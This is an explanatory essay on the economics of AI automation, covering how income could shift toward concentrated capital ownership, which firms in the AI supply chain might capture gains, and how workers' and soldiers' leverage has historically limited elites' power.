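If machines could do all work, they would stay useful as they multiplied, and income would come to follow the distribution of wealth. Trammell and Patel argue that this would happen even if some jobs remained, as long as each human-made product had a machine-made alternative that buyers liked about as much.

Wealth is much less equal than income. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They revised the wealth figure from 0.83 after the UBS report behind it went offline.) About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone owned the same mix of assets and nearly all income went to capital, the income Gini would rise to around 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

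However, people with little wealth own a different mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in property, usually a home, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people. Trammell and Patel expect both sources of value to matter less over time. Their claim about proximity is debatable, since people may still want to live near their friends when nobody has to commute.

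Company shares, which stand to gain more from automation, are far more concentrated. Their breakdown of American households' publicly traded stock in 2023 is as follows.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Part of all publicly traded stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

The average household in the top 1% thus owned about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. If everyone within each group owned the same amount, these figures would imply a Gini coefficient of 0.9. Holdings vary within each group, so the real coefficient is higher. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. Ownership of young private companies, which might gain the most from AI, is even more concentrated.

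Automation can widen these gaps well before it is complete. In a 2022 model by Restrepo, Benjamin Moll and Lukasz Rachel, automation creates more uses for capital, which raises the return on wealth. People who already own a lot then grow richer faster, while wages at the bottom may stagnate. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell, 2026) cites this model as one of several.

### Why the gap could keep growing

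If every owner saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and never lost a fortune, inequality would settle at a high level, which Trammell and Patel suggest would be an income Gini of around 0.95. Inequality would keep rising if some owners persistently saved more than others.

Suppose two families start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year on it. One reinvests half of its income and the other a quarter, so their fortunes grow at 10% and 5% a year. After 50 years, the first family is about ten times as rich as the second. In the past, returns would have fallen and wages risen as other people accumulated capital, which would have limited the gap, and sooner or later an heir would have spent the money. Under full automation, accumulating capital would no longer lower returns or raise wages. Better trusts and longer lives could make heirs less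 likely to spend the fortune.

Higher returns for the rich would widen the gap further. Small investors can buy shares only in companies listed on a stock market, and many young companies grow fastest before they list. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in unpublished technology, which outsiders struggle to judge and the company would rather not describe. Large investors can afford to investigate the technology, so they will pay more for a stake than the public would.

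Trammell has since become less worried about this. He told Patel that, excluding tiny companies, well under 20% of the value of American companies is in private companies, and that AI could make it cheaper to meet the disclosure rules for a listing. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. He also guessed that investing would keep getting easier for ordinary people, as it has for a long time. That would help people who have savings to invest, but not the quarter of Americans with no wealth.

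New companies have also made it harder for old fortunes to stay dominant, because much of the gain goes to founders and early employees who did not start out rich. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once AI systems can start and run companies, because the AI doing the entrepreneur's work would be capital that somebody already owns.

Inheritance would matter more, for a similar reason. Young people now save part of their wages and own capital by the time they retire. If wages became negligible next to income from capital, a child's position would depend on how rich the parents were, how many children they had and how much they passed on. A family that spent its fortune could not earn it back from wages. Charitable foundations could also grow very large. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but they would still grow quickly if they earned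 20% or 30%.

All this concerns relative positions. Trammell pointed out to Patel that small savers could still become rich in absolute terms if returns were high, because a little saving would buy a lot of machine-made goods the following year. In the 100-person economy, someone who owned 1 of the 9,900 units of compute would have twice the income of someone who owned none.

### Countries that own little

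For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They had plenty of workers who produced little, and imported machines and methods quickly made those workers more productive. Once machines can do the work anywhere, a large workforce no longer attracts investors. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with, so a country that started with a tenth of another's capital per person would remain at about a tenth of its income per person.

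Natural resources might help a few countries, such as the Gulf states, where American companies are building data centres because of the oil. But payments for natural resources make up only about 5% of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, their combined share of income might not exceed 5% for a long time. Countries also don't always own the resources within their borders. Piketty found that foreigners own about half of South Africa's.

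Imas is less sure that the gap has to persist. He told Patel that mobile banking is far more common in Nigeria than in Germany because Nigerians skipped the stage before it, and suggested that AI could allow a similar jump if good models are available to everyone. He also described a much worse possibility, where rich countries automate production of the goods they now import and poor countries lose their customers. In the first case, cheap access to AI would help Nigerian businesses but would not make Nigerians owners of the data centres.

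### How far the capital share would rise

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could make capital a much better substitute for labour and that capital's share of income would then rise, but he argues that it need not reach 100%. Investors add machines only while the return covers what they require for waiting (he suggests 3% to 5% a year) plus the value the machines lose each year. If the return falls to this minimum as machines accumulate, investors stop adding them and capital's share stops rising.

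For example, suppose the elasticity is 2 and capital in the economy in the table above initially earns 20% a year before depreciation. As capital per worker grows k times, the return falls to 8% + 12%/√k. If investors need a return of 12%, they stop adding capital per worker when it has grown ninefold, and the capital share settles at 67%. If they need 10%, they stop at 36 times, with a share of 80%. If they need only 7%, they never stop, because the return never falls below 8%, and the share keeps rising towards 100%.

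The first two cases are what Albrecht calls the transition scenario, where the capital share might reach 50%, 60% or 70% while labour still matters. He thinks the economy could stay there for a long time even if it eventually went further, and he faults Trammell and Patel for skipping it. In this example, the labour share reaches zero for every hurdle below 8%, whereas Albrecht describes a share of zero as a knife-edge that requires exactly the right conditions. Better machines would widen the range of hurdles for which this happens, since doubling what each machine can do would raise the minimum return from 8% to 16%.

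In Restrepo's model, each extra unit of compute produces the same amount, so the return does not fall as compute accumulates. Albrecht replies that a scarce input such as land could still lower the return. That would limit machine owners' income, but most of the difference would go to landowners. In the earlier example with land, compute received slightly less than half of output, and workers received 0.5%.

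Albrecht's most interesting argument is that the rapid progress allowing machines to replace people also makes last year's machines less valuable. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, an investor who wants to earn 3% after that loss needs a return of 33%, however many machines already exist.

But hardware loses value so quickly partly because newer hardware does the same work for less money. Suppose a chip costs $100 and has to earn $33 in its first year. If a chip with the same performance costs $70 a year later, it has to earn only about $23. Investors demand more from each dollar they invest, but the same amount of computing takes fewer dollars to buy, so obsolescence by itself does not stop the stock of computing from growing. That growth depends on whether the value of computing falls even faster than its cost.

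For most of the history of computers it did. Patel cites a finding by the economist Charles Jones that the fraction of the economy spent on computing has been falling, even though the number of transistors in the world has multiplied perhaps a trillionfold. But as of June 2026, an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since, as Patel noted in the interview. The falling share of spending favours Albrecht's view and the higher rents favour Trammell and Patel's, but a few years of high rents may only mean that chip factories have not caught up with demand.

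Even the transition scenario would make ownership far more important than it is now. If 70% of national income went to capital, and all capital were as concentrated as American stock was in 2023, the richest 1% would receive about 38% of national income before counting any wages. If all national income went to capital, they would receive 54%. In the transition scenario, the poorest half would get less than 1% of national income from capital and would depend almost entirely on what they could earn from the remaining 30%.

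### Whether people would spend their money on other people

Labour could keep a high share even if machines could do everything, provided that people wanted some things because other people made them. Trammell takes up this possibility with a simple formula for how satisfied people are with what they consume:

10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human-made goods, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only up to 1, so people in the example don't care much whether a human made something. But if L stays at 1 while K grows, the share of their money that people spend on human-made goods rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that a few more are worth almost nothing to them, while a concert is worth as much as before.

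Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, gives reasons to think something like this could happen. As farming became more productive, people spent a smaller share of their income on food and more on services. He expects AI to shift spending again, to what he calls the relational sector, where part of the value comes from the person who provides the service, as with a nurse, a teacher or a tailor. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much higher for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being one of a kind raised a print's value by 44% if a human made it, but by only 21% if AI generated it.

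A preference among art buyers may not extend to most of what people buy. Imas told Patel that economists lack data on how much customers would pay to keep a person involved in other services. He also accepts that labour's share could fall, though he expects it to stay substantial in rich countries.

Trammell thinks human-made goods will slow the decline of the labour share but probably not prevent it. Natural beaches and historical artefacts would be scarce too, since no more of them can be made. People, companies and governments may never have enough of some machine-made things, such as weapons, because they want more than their rivals have. Consuming human-made goods also takes time, so people might turn down a mediocre play, even a free one, to spend the evening on something better.

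His main argument is that inventors keep creating new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend everything on singers. Almost nobody spends much on singers today, because cars and smartphones were invented. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today, although its maker could keep it as scarce as it liked. In a reply to Imas, Trammell wrote that AI would speed this up by inventing new products as well as making the old ones cheaply.

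Both economists cite the same study by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to make. Imas takes this as evidence that growth creates demand for human work. Trammell stresses Hubmer's other finding, that the labour share fell anyway, because new technology created uses for capital faster than rising incomes increased the demand for labour. Imas doubts that the share has fallen. If he is right about the accounting, Trammell loses his best recent example, though the argument from new products would still hold.

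The capital share could end up depending mostly on the tastes of the very rich. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors, but most of his wealth stays in Meta, which uses it to build data centres. People who would rather accumulate capital than hire performers will save more, so over time they will own more of the economy and account for more of its spending. Trammell writes that, in principle, two people competing to own the most capital could be enough to drive the capital share to 100%. He told Patel that a rising capital share remains his central prediction, "though it could go either way".

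Even a high labour share might do little for most workers if a few star performers earned most of it.

### Whether ownership would last

The AI policy researcher Séb Krier doubts that anyone can usefully forecast this far ahead. According to Albrecht, he too considers Trammell and Patel's endpoint a knife-edge. In a comment that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Dos Capital*, Krier argues that such predictions rest on many assumptions, any of which could change the result, and that people forget how fragile this makes them. Five independent assumptions that are each 80% likely will all hold only about a third of the time. Krier finds long-term predictions useful for widening the range of options, but rarely solid enough to act on now.

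This objection is stronger against Trammell and Patel's claims about the distant future than against their account of the next few decades. Their predictions about who will own galaxies assume that property law will survive for a very long time. They need to assume much less to predict that shareholders will gain if machines replace workers, and the ownership figures are already known.

Zvi names some of the longer forecast's unstated assumptions. One is that people, not AI systems, keep owning the capital. If the law allowed AI systems to hold property, they would probably invest better than people and could end up with nearly all of it. Another is that everyone keeps respecting property rights even when a few owners have almost everything.

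Zvi also disagrees with Patel about how much inequality would matter if those assumptions held. Patel thinks it would be hard to justify such vast fortunes even if everyone were rich. Zvi would happily live in a world where other people owned galaxies, if he had a thousand times what he has now and he and his family did not age or die. But he accepts that people are often right to fear great wealth because it brings power. If voters kept control of the state, he would expect them to redistribute on a massive scale. If they lost it, whoever took control would decide what ownership was worth.

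## Which companies could keep the gains, and when competition passes them on

If machines did most of the work, most income would go to owners of capital, but some owners would get far more than others. AI might enrich the companies that develop models or those that make chips, or it might mostly benefit customers through lower prices.

Suppose an insurer pays staff $1.20 to process a claim, and an AI system can do it with 20 cents' worth of electricity, equipment and other resources. Each claim then produces a gain of one dollar. Any company in the supply chain, from the chipmaker to the insurer, might keep part of that dollar as rent, which is income above what a company needs to make its investment worthwhile. How much each can keep depends on its buyers' alternatives. A developer with the only model able to process claims could charge the insurer almost $1.20. If a rival had an equally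 good model, the two would undercut each other until the price was close to 20 cents.

### Who could keep the dollar

Chip makers can keep part of the gains when chips are scarce. Developers bid against one another for the supply, so the cost of processing a claim might rise from 20 cents to 70. The extra 50 cents would go to the chip makers, even if the developers made no profit. New factories would bring the price down, but only if their builders could get the specialised equipment.

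Data centre operators buy the chips and rent out computing. They compete with each other, but a newcomer also needs a site and electricity. Akimitsu (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that a typical new power plant in the US waits about five years for a grid connection. While newcomers wait for electricity, operators that already have power can charge more.

A developer can keep some of the gain if its model is better than the others or if customers find it hard to leave. The insurer can keep the dollar while its rivals pay $1.20 per claim. Once they all use AI, competition among insurers passes the dollar on to policyholders. Policyholders gain in proportion to what they buy, so lower prices do little for someone who has lost their income.

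The claims handlers whose past decisions helped train the model may get nothing. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) point out in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero. Most of its value then goes to whoever can gather and process large amounts of it.

When two separate companies in the supply chain both lack competition, part of the gain is lost. Suppose the most each customer would pay for a task is spread evenly between nothing and $1, and running the model costs almost nothing. A company that owned the whole chain would earn the most by charging 50 cents, and half the customers would buy. If one monopolist made the chips and sold them to another that developed the model, the chip maker would charge 50 cents, the developer would add 25 cents, and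 only a quarter of the customers would buy. Together the two companies would earn 25% less than the single owner, and customers would be worse off too. A merger between two such companies can therefore lower prices, although it can also help the merged company shut out rivals.

### What innovators kept in the past

Customers have historically received nearly all of the gain from new technology. An early version of a study by the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept about 2.2% of the value of innovation as profit from 1948 to 2001. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that the share was tiny. Profits shrink as competitors copy an innovation, just as an alchemist who could turn lead into gold would get rich only until other people learned how and gold became cheap.

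The share can be this small because an invention usually stays useful long after the inventor has lost the lead. Suppose an invention is worth $1 billion a year for ever. The inventor keeps all of it at first, but that share halves every eight months as rivals catch up. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the invention is worth $20 billion today, and the inventor gets about $0.9 billion of that, or less than 5%. If the share halved only every eight years, the inventor would get 37%. AI developers could therefore do much better than past innovators if their leads lasted longer.

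AI companies could become extremely rich even if they kept only 2% of the value they created. If that value equalled the roughly $50 trillion a year that the world spends on labour, their share would be $1 trillion a year.

Companies may also keep more of the gains than they did in most of the period Nordhaus studied. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that corporate profits rose from 7.2% of American gross domestic income in 1980 to 11.7%. Akimitsu cites research that found the average markup over marginal cost rose from 21% to 61% after 1980. But Akimitsu also cites a study that found narrowly defined product markets typically became less concentrated between 1994 and 2019. These figures don't show how much of the rise in profits and markups came from innovation.

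Nordhaus's figure leaves out the ordinary return on machines. In Restrepo's model, that return makes up nearly all income, even under perfect competition. Competition could therefore eliminate AI developers' rents without giving workers a larger share of income.

### The case for concentration

Training a model is expensive but answering one more question costs little, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add that one model can check code, plan a holiday and give health advice. A developer that has paid to train a model for one market can therefore enter others cheaply.

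Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute for leading models had been growing about threefold a year. If customers pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $5 billion a year to stay at the frontier, the market can support six developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier then triples while that surplus doubles, there is room for four, and after another such year for only two. Korinek and Vipra do not know whether training costs or the market will grow faster. If the market keeps up with training costs, the number of developers need not shrink to a few.

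Companies that are already ahead have other advantages. Researchers want to work where there is plenty of compute, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. Google and Meta can train on data from their own platforms. By 2024, 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software, and such blocks probably hurt newcomers more than they hurt companies that had already copied the pages. Users also tend to stay with a product they know.

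Developers can influence which of their customers succeed. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. An insurer with a similar head start could keep the whole dollar until its rivals caught up. The LPE Project warns that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over other developers' models. A developer could also start selling insurance itself. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) calls this kind of expansion into customers' markets the "Cannibalization Effect".

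Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI speeds up AI research, and further progress does not become too difficult too quickly, the leading laboratory could pull away until nobody else could compete. A laboratory with a better model can develop the next one faster, and that model speeds up the work again. The laboratory can do this with models it has not released, so low prices for the models on sale would not show whether the process had begun.

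### The case against

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a large fixed cost is not enough to exclude rivals. A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply a market more cheaply than two:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Here C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts the two firms would make. Goldstein and Salib suggest that training GPT-5 might have cost OpenAI $1 billion and serving its users about $5 billion a year, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On these figures, one firm would spend $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model and shared the users would spend $7 billion between them. One firm is cheaper, so the strict definition fits, but training a second model adds only a sixth to the total cost, and the revenue would easily cover the full $7 billion.

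A rival willing to wait can train an equally good model for much less. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a considerably better one for just over $5 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training possible, but other developers can now use the published methods without repeating it. Goldstein and Salib say the best freely available models are about six months behind the leaders.

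The two sides also disagree about data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* models a loop in which customers' use of a model generates data that improve it and attract more customers. If the loop is strong compared with how fast the data go out of date, the market tips towards monopoly. According to the paper, newer training methods strengthen the loop. Goldstein and Salib think they weaken it, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, which engineers can write without any customers. Their argument is more convincing for mathematics and code than for work such as nursing or plumbing, where the best material to practise on might come from people doing the job. Korinek and Vipra themselves say that user data are not the main source of improvement.

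Garicano and Saa-Requejo add in *Three theses on AI value capture* that business customers can switch models by changing a setting, and usually keep the data needed to adapt a model to their work. Developers also have to spend their revenue on the next model to avoid falling behind. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its earnings from it on trying to stay ahead, and needed rescuing by 1980.

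How well rivals six months behind the leader protect customers depends on how fast AI improves. At the rate METR reported in November, the length of task that models can complete roughly triples in six months. If AI research sped up until that length doubled every month, the models of a rival six months behind could complete only tasks one sixty-fourth as long. Rivals could stay the same number of months behind the leader, as Goldstein and Salib expect, while falling further behind in ability, as Korinek and Vipra fear. An insurer might be satisfied with the older model for routine claims, but a hedge fund using it to trade against the owner of the newer one would probably lose money.

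Goldstein and Salib illustrate their view with a scenario for 2045 in which world output is $672 trillion and four AI developers have automated about 6% of the economy. Each developer takes in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds profit margins to 1%, so their combined profit is $400 billion, or 0.06% of world output. Goldstein and Salib suggest that wealth inequality might be lower than it is today. But the developers would also pay $39.6 trillion in costs, mostly for energy and compute. If few people worked in power plants and data centres, much of this money would go to the owners of those plants, the chips and the land. Goldstein and Salib accept that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could take the surplus.

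### Market shares, prices and profits in 2026

Akimitsu compares the links using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms would score 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Link | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% for the largest firm | about 1,150 |
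| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% for the largest firm | 4,174 |
| AI chips | 86% for one firm | not available |
| Advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% for ASML | about 10,000 |

The differences matter because a few competitors can be enough to remove most of a monopolist's pricing power. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a standard model in which pricing power is inversely proportional to the number of equal firms. Going from one firm to four removes 75% of the monopolist's pricing power, while going from ten to twenty-five removes only 6% of it.

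The figure for AI models probably makes that market look more competitive than it is. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many different models, so its users are unusually willing to switch. It also measures use, and cheap models can be used heavily while bringing in little money. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, against 33% for American developers' models. In May, Garicano and Saa-Requejo put the price of a popular Chinese model at $1.15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text) and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. If all the Chinese models on OpenRouter charged $1.15 and all the American ones $25, the Chinese models would receive only about 8% of the spending.

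Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the cheap models limit what the leaders can charge. That limit seems rather high, since some customers pay about 22 times as much for a better model. Still, prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 at its release in April 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August.

Falling prices can reflect either lower costs or lower profits, so prices alone do not show who keeps the gain. Model developers' profits look small so far. In May 2026, Anthropic told investors that it expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, more than double the previous quarter's, and its first operating profit, of about $559 million, a margin of around 5%. The company reportedly expected to return to losses later in the year. However, heavy spending on the next model lowers current profit, so low profits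 could come from a company that is building a lasting lead or from one that will never earn the money back.

The evidence of rents is better for chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that AI chips used 9% of the output of one of TSMC's advanced production processes in 2025, and that analysts expected them to use 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. The rising rental price of the H100 is another sign that chips are scarce. Goldstein and Salib agree that Nvidia's margins remain high, but note that AMD, Intel and Google are trying to compete with it. Nvidia and TSMC have been rationing orders instead of charging as much as buyers would pay, apparently to help the market grow. Part of the rent therefore goes to large cloud companies with long-term contracts, which get chips for less than others would pay.

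The companies that use AI may do well too. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think most organisations lack the ability to reorganise their work more than they lack intelligence. For example, the American government spent $27 billion from 2009 to digitise medical records, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day filling them in. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the firms that manage to reorganise to keep much of the gain. But this skill brings extra profit only while competitors lack it. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that in most technological revolutions large, integrated firms capture the gains first, while smaller ones struggle with costs.

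### Chinese models and American data centres

Free Chinese models already give American companies an alternative to the leading developers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a November report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. It names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the adopters, and says that companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairs consider the models' use a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. If they are right about the removal, switching is harder than Garicano and Saa-Requejo suggest, at least once a company has built products around a model.

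Chinese models may also be further behind the leading models than their developers claim. A reader who had co-written an earlier proposal for a public European AI laboratory replied to Garicano and Saa-Requejo that the gap was growing. The reader cited a US government evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and suspected that Chinese developers had inflated their own test results, though a shortage of compute might explain part of the gap.

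Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, but it suggests why a Chinese developer could match an American model a few months later and still have trouble running as many copies. An American company can download the Chinese model and run it on American computers, which lowers what it pays for the model but not for compute.

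### Why cheap access can leave control in a few hands

Even if competition passed the whole dollar on to customers, they would not have equal use of AI. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether people can get an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks on someone's behalf), how good it is, and how many they can run. They expect broad access to basic agents but continuing inequality in the most valuable uses, since developers can sell a cheap version to everyone and charge more for better planning or larger teams of agents.

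Lower prices do not close the gap between how much agent work a person and a large company can buy. Suppose an hour of an agent's work falls from $10 to $1. Someone who spends $10 a day can now buy ten hours instead of one, while a company that spends $1 million a day can buy a million hours instead of 100,000, still 100,000 times as many. This hardly matters to a person who wants medical advice, but it matters a lot to a tenant whose agent faces a large landlord's agents in court. Sharp and colleagues note that each extra copy of the same agent improves results less, which limits the landlord's advantage. The landlord's best agent might also be no better than the tenant's, and without any agent, the tenant might have had no help at all.

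Open-weight models give users more independence, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once users have downloaded it. But users still need compute and the skill to run the model, and an agent is of limited use if banks, software platforms and database owners block it. Companies that control this access can decide what other people's agents can do. People with few alternatives are likely to depend on agents the most, and would suffer most if the service were interrupted.

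Having many models to choose from can hide this dependence. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that competing models may all rely on the same cloud company or chip supplier. That company can set rules about who may use AI and for what, and people who cannot go elsewhere or appeal must accept them, even if the service is cheap.

A supplier can have this kind of control while receiving almost none of what customers pay for the final product. Akimitsu shows that when an input makes up a small share of a product's cost, a rise in its price raises the product's cost only in proportion to that share. If gallium, a metal used in chips, were 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by 0.1%. But without any gallium, a manufacturer could not make the chip at all. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium,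 and in 2024 it banned exports of the metal to the United States.

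## How the need for workers, officials and soldiers limits power

Workers, officials and soldiers have long had leverage over their employers and rulers because they could stop work. Their leverage depends on how much would be lost if they stopped, which can be far more than they are paid. China has similar leverage over chipmakers through its supply of gallium.

Rulers and owners have needed other people to produce things, run the administration and use force. Workers can strike, slow down or leave. Officials can resign, leak a plan, or follow an order so literally that it fails. Soldiers can desert or refuse to fire on a crowd, and civilians can refuse to become soldiers. Napoleon needed conscripts to dominate Europe, but according to *Drafting the Great Army*, draft dodging soon became an obstacle.

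A ruler whose soldiers obey can jail strikers and force officials out, so people whose work is essential may still have no say, like the slaves in Aristotle's Greece. In the late 19th century King Leopold II of Belgium extracted a fortune from the Congo, where he mainly had to satisfy the Force Publique, the armed force that kept the system going. But soldiers also depend on other people to feed them, pay them and tell them where to go.

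### What a walkout would cost

Suppose one person owns all the compute in the 100-person economy. With 100 units of compute, output is 200. If the other 99 people walk out, the owner's work and compute still produce 101, so output falls by 49.5%. With 9,900 units of compute, the same walkout reduces output from 10,000 to 9,901, or by about 1%.

Even the 49.5% figure overstates the strikers' power over a private owner. Each striker earns 1 and adds 1 to output, so the owner loses 99 units of output but saves 99 in wages. The walkout hurts only those who gain more from the workers than they pay them, such as a government that taxes their output. If the government takes 30% of output, the walkout cuts its revenue from 60 to about 30 when there are 100 units of compute, but only from 3,000 to about 2,970 when there are 9,900.

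People have far more leverage when machines can do only part of the work. In the earlier version with two equally important kinds of work, machines did one kind, people did the other, and output was about 1,990. If 99 people walked out, only the owner would be left to do the human part. Output would fall to 199, and the owner's income would fall by about 80%, from 1,005 to 199. A workforce can therefore have the most power shortly before machines can do the rest of its job, which would be a good time to bargain for lasting protections.

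### Why elites gave other people the vote

In early 19th-century Britain, a small elite controlled the government. The elite extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although the new voters were likely to tax it more heavily. Taxes did rise, from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% by 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elite was trying to avoid a revolution.

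It could have tried to keep power and pay people off. But people would have had little reason to expect the payments to continue once the danger had passed, whereas the vote would let them set taxes themselves.

In a small example of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, ninety poor people earn 1 a year each and ten rich people earn 11 each, so total income is 200. A revolution would destroy 40% of the economy and give the rest to the poor, who would get about 1.33 a year each. In a democracy, the poor would vote for a 50% tax and share the revenue equally among everyone, which would raise their income to 1.5. At any higher rate, people would move their wealth out of the state's reach. The poor would therefore prefer democracy to revolution, and revolution to the way things are. But a revolution can succeed only in some years, for instance when the poor are well organised.

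Suppose the elite keeps power and raises the poor's income to the same 1.5, but only in dangerous years. In safe years it falls back to 1. If one year in ten is dangerous, and people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, the offer is worth a steady income of about 1.1. The poor would do better to revolt, so the elite has to give them the vote. If nine years in ten are dangerous, the offer is worth about 1.46, and the elite can stay in power by paying.

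In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruling elite extends the vote when the threat of revolution is occasional, but only redistributes money when the threat is constant. They think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced the welfare state.

In safe years the elite in the model pays nothing, so if machines made every year safe, it would never have to offer anything. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, because excluding people who have formed parties would be difficult. For existing democracies, a lot depends on whether that assumption would still hold.

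Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class all probably contributed to the reforms, especially to votes for women. But they regard the threat of revolution as the main reason that poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

The threat of revolution is hard to measure, because rulers who give in to it may prevent the revolution. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore looked at revolutions in other countries, which could embolden radicals at home and frighten their rulers. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king hastily offered concessions, including voting reform, as revolution spread across central Europe. When Lord Grey introduced Britain's reform bill after the French revolution of 1830, he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

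Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 largest in their main analysis. In some versions they gave more weight to events that were nearby or in countries with a related language. They studied the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries and the dates of voting reforms in a wider group of 21.

Each additional revolution abroad was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a reform. If a country had a 5% chance of reform in a normal year, 75% higher odds would make that chance about 8.4%.

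Countries that were about to reform anyway may have been more exposed to revolutions abroad, so Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, education, war, inequality and other possible causes. They calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. This makes fear of revolution a likely cause of the reforms. The study provides less evidence about how much power the new voters got, since elites often kept an upper chamber that could veto laws.

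Their model also lets the elite use repression. When a threat is serious enough to need a response, the elite chooses reform if repression would cost its members more than they would lose under democracy from then on. Suppose a member earns 10 a year under the old regime, would earn 8 in a democracy, and values each year's income at 95% of the previous year's. The total loss from democracy would be 40, so this member would prefer reform if repression cost 50, but not if it cost 30. The same news from abroad could therefore lead to a new voting law in one country and a crackdown in another.

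### How many supporters a ruler needs

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the rich as one player and the poor as another. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, object that this rules out a ruler buying off only some of the poor. They use selectorate theory, in which the selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. A dictator's coalition might be a few generals and officials, while a democratic leader might need about half of the voters.

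The cheapest way to keep a coalition happy depends on its size. A ruler with 1,000 units of money could give ten supporters 100 each. Ten thousand supporters would get only 0.1 each, so the ruler would do better to spend the money on something they can all use, such as public health, which also benefits people outside the coalition.

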